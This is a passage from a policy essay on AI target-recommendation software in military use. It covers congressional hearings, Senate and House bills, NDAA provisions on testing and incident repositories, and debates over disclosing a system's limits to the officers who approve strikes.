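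Even a legislator interested in military AI may not know whether it is being used in targeting. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as saying that there was no reason to believe AI had been used in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know "for a fact". Mehr is an Iranian agency with an obvious interest in the subject, but if the quotation is accurate, a senator who had written a bill on military AI was unsure of something that Admiral Cooper had discussed on social media and a Pentagon official had described under oath.

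On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't pass legislation, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists decision support systems among the subjects and names five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). None of the listed witnesses came from the Pentagon or a supplier, so the commission could not put the concern to anyone who held the records.

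By 2 November, eight months after Minab, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. "Humans make decisions" would adequately answer a question about who decides, but not a request for the share of AI nominations that approvers rejected in March, the median time they took, or the number of strikes for which they opened a source that didn't depend on the software.

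### The bills

Six Senate bills from May and June 2026 would produce some of these records. The table shows what each would add to testing or record-keeping, according to Just Security.

| Sponsors | What the bill would add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs; documentation and audits for high-consequence uses | What counts as uncertain |
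| Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence and of people and software together; a named commander for each engagement or class of engagements; a store of incident reports | What a system must achieve to pass |
| Kelly | Retention of records on targeting decisions; training in working with machines | Which details staff must keep |
| Coons and Reed | Testing throughout a system's life; categories based on the human judgement needed | Benchmarks, and who does the testing |
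| Slotkin | Proof that a system errs no more often than trained operators, before the secretary of defense may waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons | Decision support |
| Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills and performance | What commanders must do with the results |

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, deals with uncertainty most directly. Sending doubtful outputs to a person for further review is a sound idea, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how the software recognises them. A rule based on confidence scores would have caught almost nothing in the Air Force test, where the scores stayed high. The rule would work better if it also covered any output from conditions that testers hadn't tried.

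Slotkin's comparison with human operators would need similar care, because the fictional detector could match trained analysts on average but do much worse than them in towns. González, a critic of her bill, told the online magazine Responsible Statecraft that "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which the bill leaves undefined, amounts to a loophole.

Several of these ideas reached the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By July the Senate's version required reviews before development and before fielding, tests in realistic conditions, and training in how to question or override a system's output. It also included a repository of incidents, which Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, describes as a way to track when AI systems break down. The relevant section, which covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous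 weapons, requires commanders and operators to hold "ultimate human responsibility", defined partly as the ability to understand "the operational context of the weapon system". This definition misses the knowledge that matters most to an officer, because she can know the district well and still not know how often the software mislabels trucks there.

The Senate version would also write Directive 3000.09 into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A later secretary could then no longer drop the directive by signing a new one, but its definitions, which may leave out Maven, would also become harder to change. The House version addresses that problem more usefully. It would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, with requirements for auditability, traceability and testing. This would settle whether the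 directive applies to target recommendations. Another House section would set up reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

Negotiators have to merge the two versions, and Congress normally votes on the result in December or January. Even the combined provisions would leave gaps. Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI, that few require reports when people rely too much on a system, and that they give little guidance on what staff must keep to reconstruct a decision. None limits the pace of targeting. An armed force could therefore log every approval in detail and still spend only a few seconds on each of thousands of decisions.

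### Would disclosure help the enemy?

An enemy who learned that the fictional detector associates netting with military vehicles would put nets over farm lorries and take them off his launchers. Armed forces therefore have good reason to keep a list of such associations secret from the enemy, but not from the officer and her commander, who have security clearances. Legislators and inspectors also regularly handle classified material. Gillibrand's bill would allow the Pentagon to delay telling Congress about some capabilities if immediate disclosure could endanger national security, which seems a fair compromise as long as the delay ends.

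Sometimes a source is too sensitive to reveal even to the officer. She can still learn that the nomination rests on two sources of different kinds, that the newer report is three days old, and that neither source had access to the other's report. Those facts would help her a good deal without identifying an informant.

Armed forces could publish totals after some months: strikes on targets that software nominated, the share of nominations that approvers refused, and confirmed mistakes. An enemy could probably make little use of last winter's refusal rate. The public still couldn't check the figures, or see test results broken down by setting during a war. Published inquiries can also leave out technical details. Holland Michel notes that the published version of the American inquiry into the Kunduz hospital strike blacked out further information about the aircraft's guidance system and its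 limitations. Outsiders therefore depend on there being enough independent inspectors who can read the whole file.

### Would users drown in information?

Holland Michel accepts that a dense display of every uncertainty, assumption and bias might make decisions worse, but he adds that leaving the information out might also lead to a bad decision. The experiments on displays support him, since adding an estimate sometimes changed how soldiers decided without making them more accurate.

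The remedy is to show only what could change the decision. In one of his examples, an error of a few metres in a target's position hardly matters where there are no civilians but could be disastrous in a city. Uncertainty about rain matters only if rain might make the weapon malfunction. So the screen could leave out an 18-metre error in position for a truck in open desert, but for a truck in a village it could show "house within the margin of error". Long lists belong on the commander's page, which she reads once, before the operation.

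This works only for factors somebody anticipated. The software can't warn her about the house if its map doesn't include it. Holland Michel also doubts that any policy can cover every characteristic of a system in every setting where it might matter.

### Would explanations persuade without informing?

Some developers offer software that explains its outputs, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most influenced a label or by having a language model write out its reasons. Holland Michel reports that it has been difficult to make such explanations simple enough to understand without leaving out too much. Highlighting a wheel can make the label "launcher" look well supported, even though tankers also have wheels.

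An armed force can test whether explanations help by giving one group of officers labels with explanations and another group the labels alone, with false nominations mixed in. The explanations help if the first group rejects more of the false nominations and roughly the same share of the sound ones. If the first group approves more of both, the explanations make officers more likely to approve nominations without helping them spot errors. No such test should count as final, because an explanation that exposes one kind of mistake may hide another.

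Plain facts can also fail to change minds. Air defence crews shot down civilian airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and over Iran in 2020. Holland Michel thinks the operators in both cases probably knew that their weapons received no data from air traffic control, but that this apparently didn't make them less certain. A disclosure is therefore more likely to work if it requires the officer to do something. When conditions fall outside the tests, for example, the software could withhold its ranking until she has opened a second source. She might still click through that source, but the log would show how long she had looked at it.

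### Would suppliers have to give up their secrets?

A company may fairly refuse to publish its model or the data it paid people to label, but little in the one-page disclosure depends on publishing either. A buyer can test the model separately in each setting without seeing inside it, as a hospital can test a scanner without its circuit diagrams. The supplier would have to describe where its training data came from, report the failures it knows of, and give notice before each update. Investigators might need more after a fatal mistake, so a contract could have a neutral party hold the full records and open them only in that case.

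A defence ministry can insist on such terms before it signs a contract, but has much less leverage once its headquarters depend on the product. With large language models, even the company may not have some of the information. Holland Michel points out that the training sets are so large that nobody may be sure what they contain, which makes it hard to foresee what will cause a failure.

### Can anyone list the assumptions?

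Nobody can list all of a model's assumptions, because it learns many that no person ever wrote down. Testing every situation isn't practical either. Six kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, four camera angles, three times of day and five vehicle states, such as netted, burnt out or under repair, make 1,440 combinations. With 100 labelled images for each, testers would need 144,000 images, more than ten times the number it might take to train one Maven algorithm, and they would still have left out decoys.

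A partial list of assumptions is still worth having. At Hawijah, the line "this estimate leaves out secondary explosions" beside the target description "bomb factory" would have stated the assumption that mattered. Staff can add to the list as reports of mistakes arrive, which is one of the best arguments for an incident repository. They can also restrict the software to the combinations that testers have tried. An expert cited by Holland Michel recommends that users reassess a system's reliability each time they take it somewhere new.

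An armed force could give its officers everything on the page above and still not know how much better they would decide until it tested them. Holland Michel writes that researchers have studied extensively how people fail to take a system's limits into account, but have "not definitively resolved" the problem even for traditional software. In 2024 he found relatively few studies of machine learning, fewer in military settings, and fewer still on decisions to use force. The experiments with cadets and soldiers since then have added evidence but not settled the matter, and none tested officers working through a real list in a real war.
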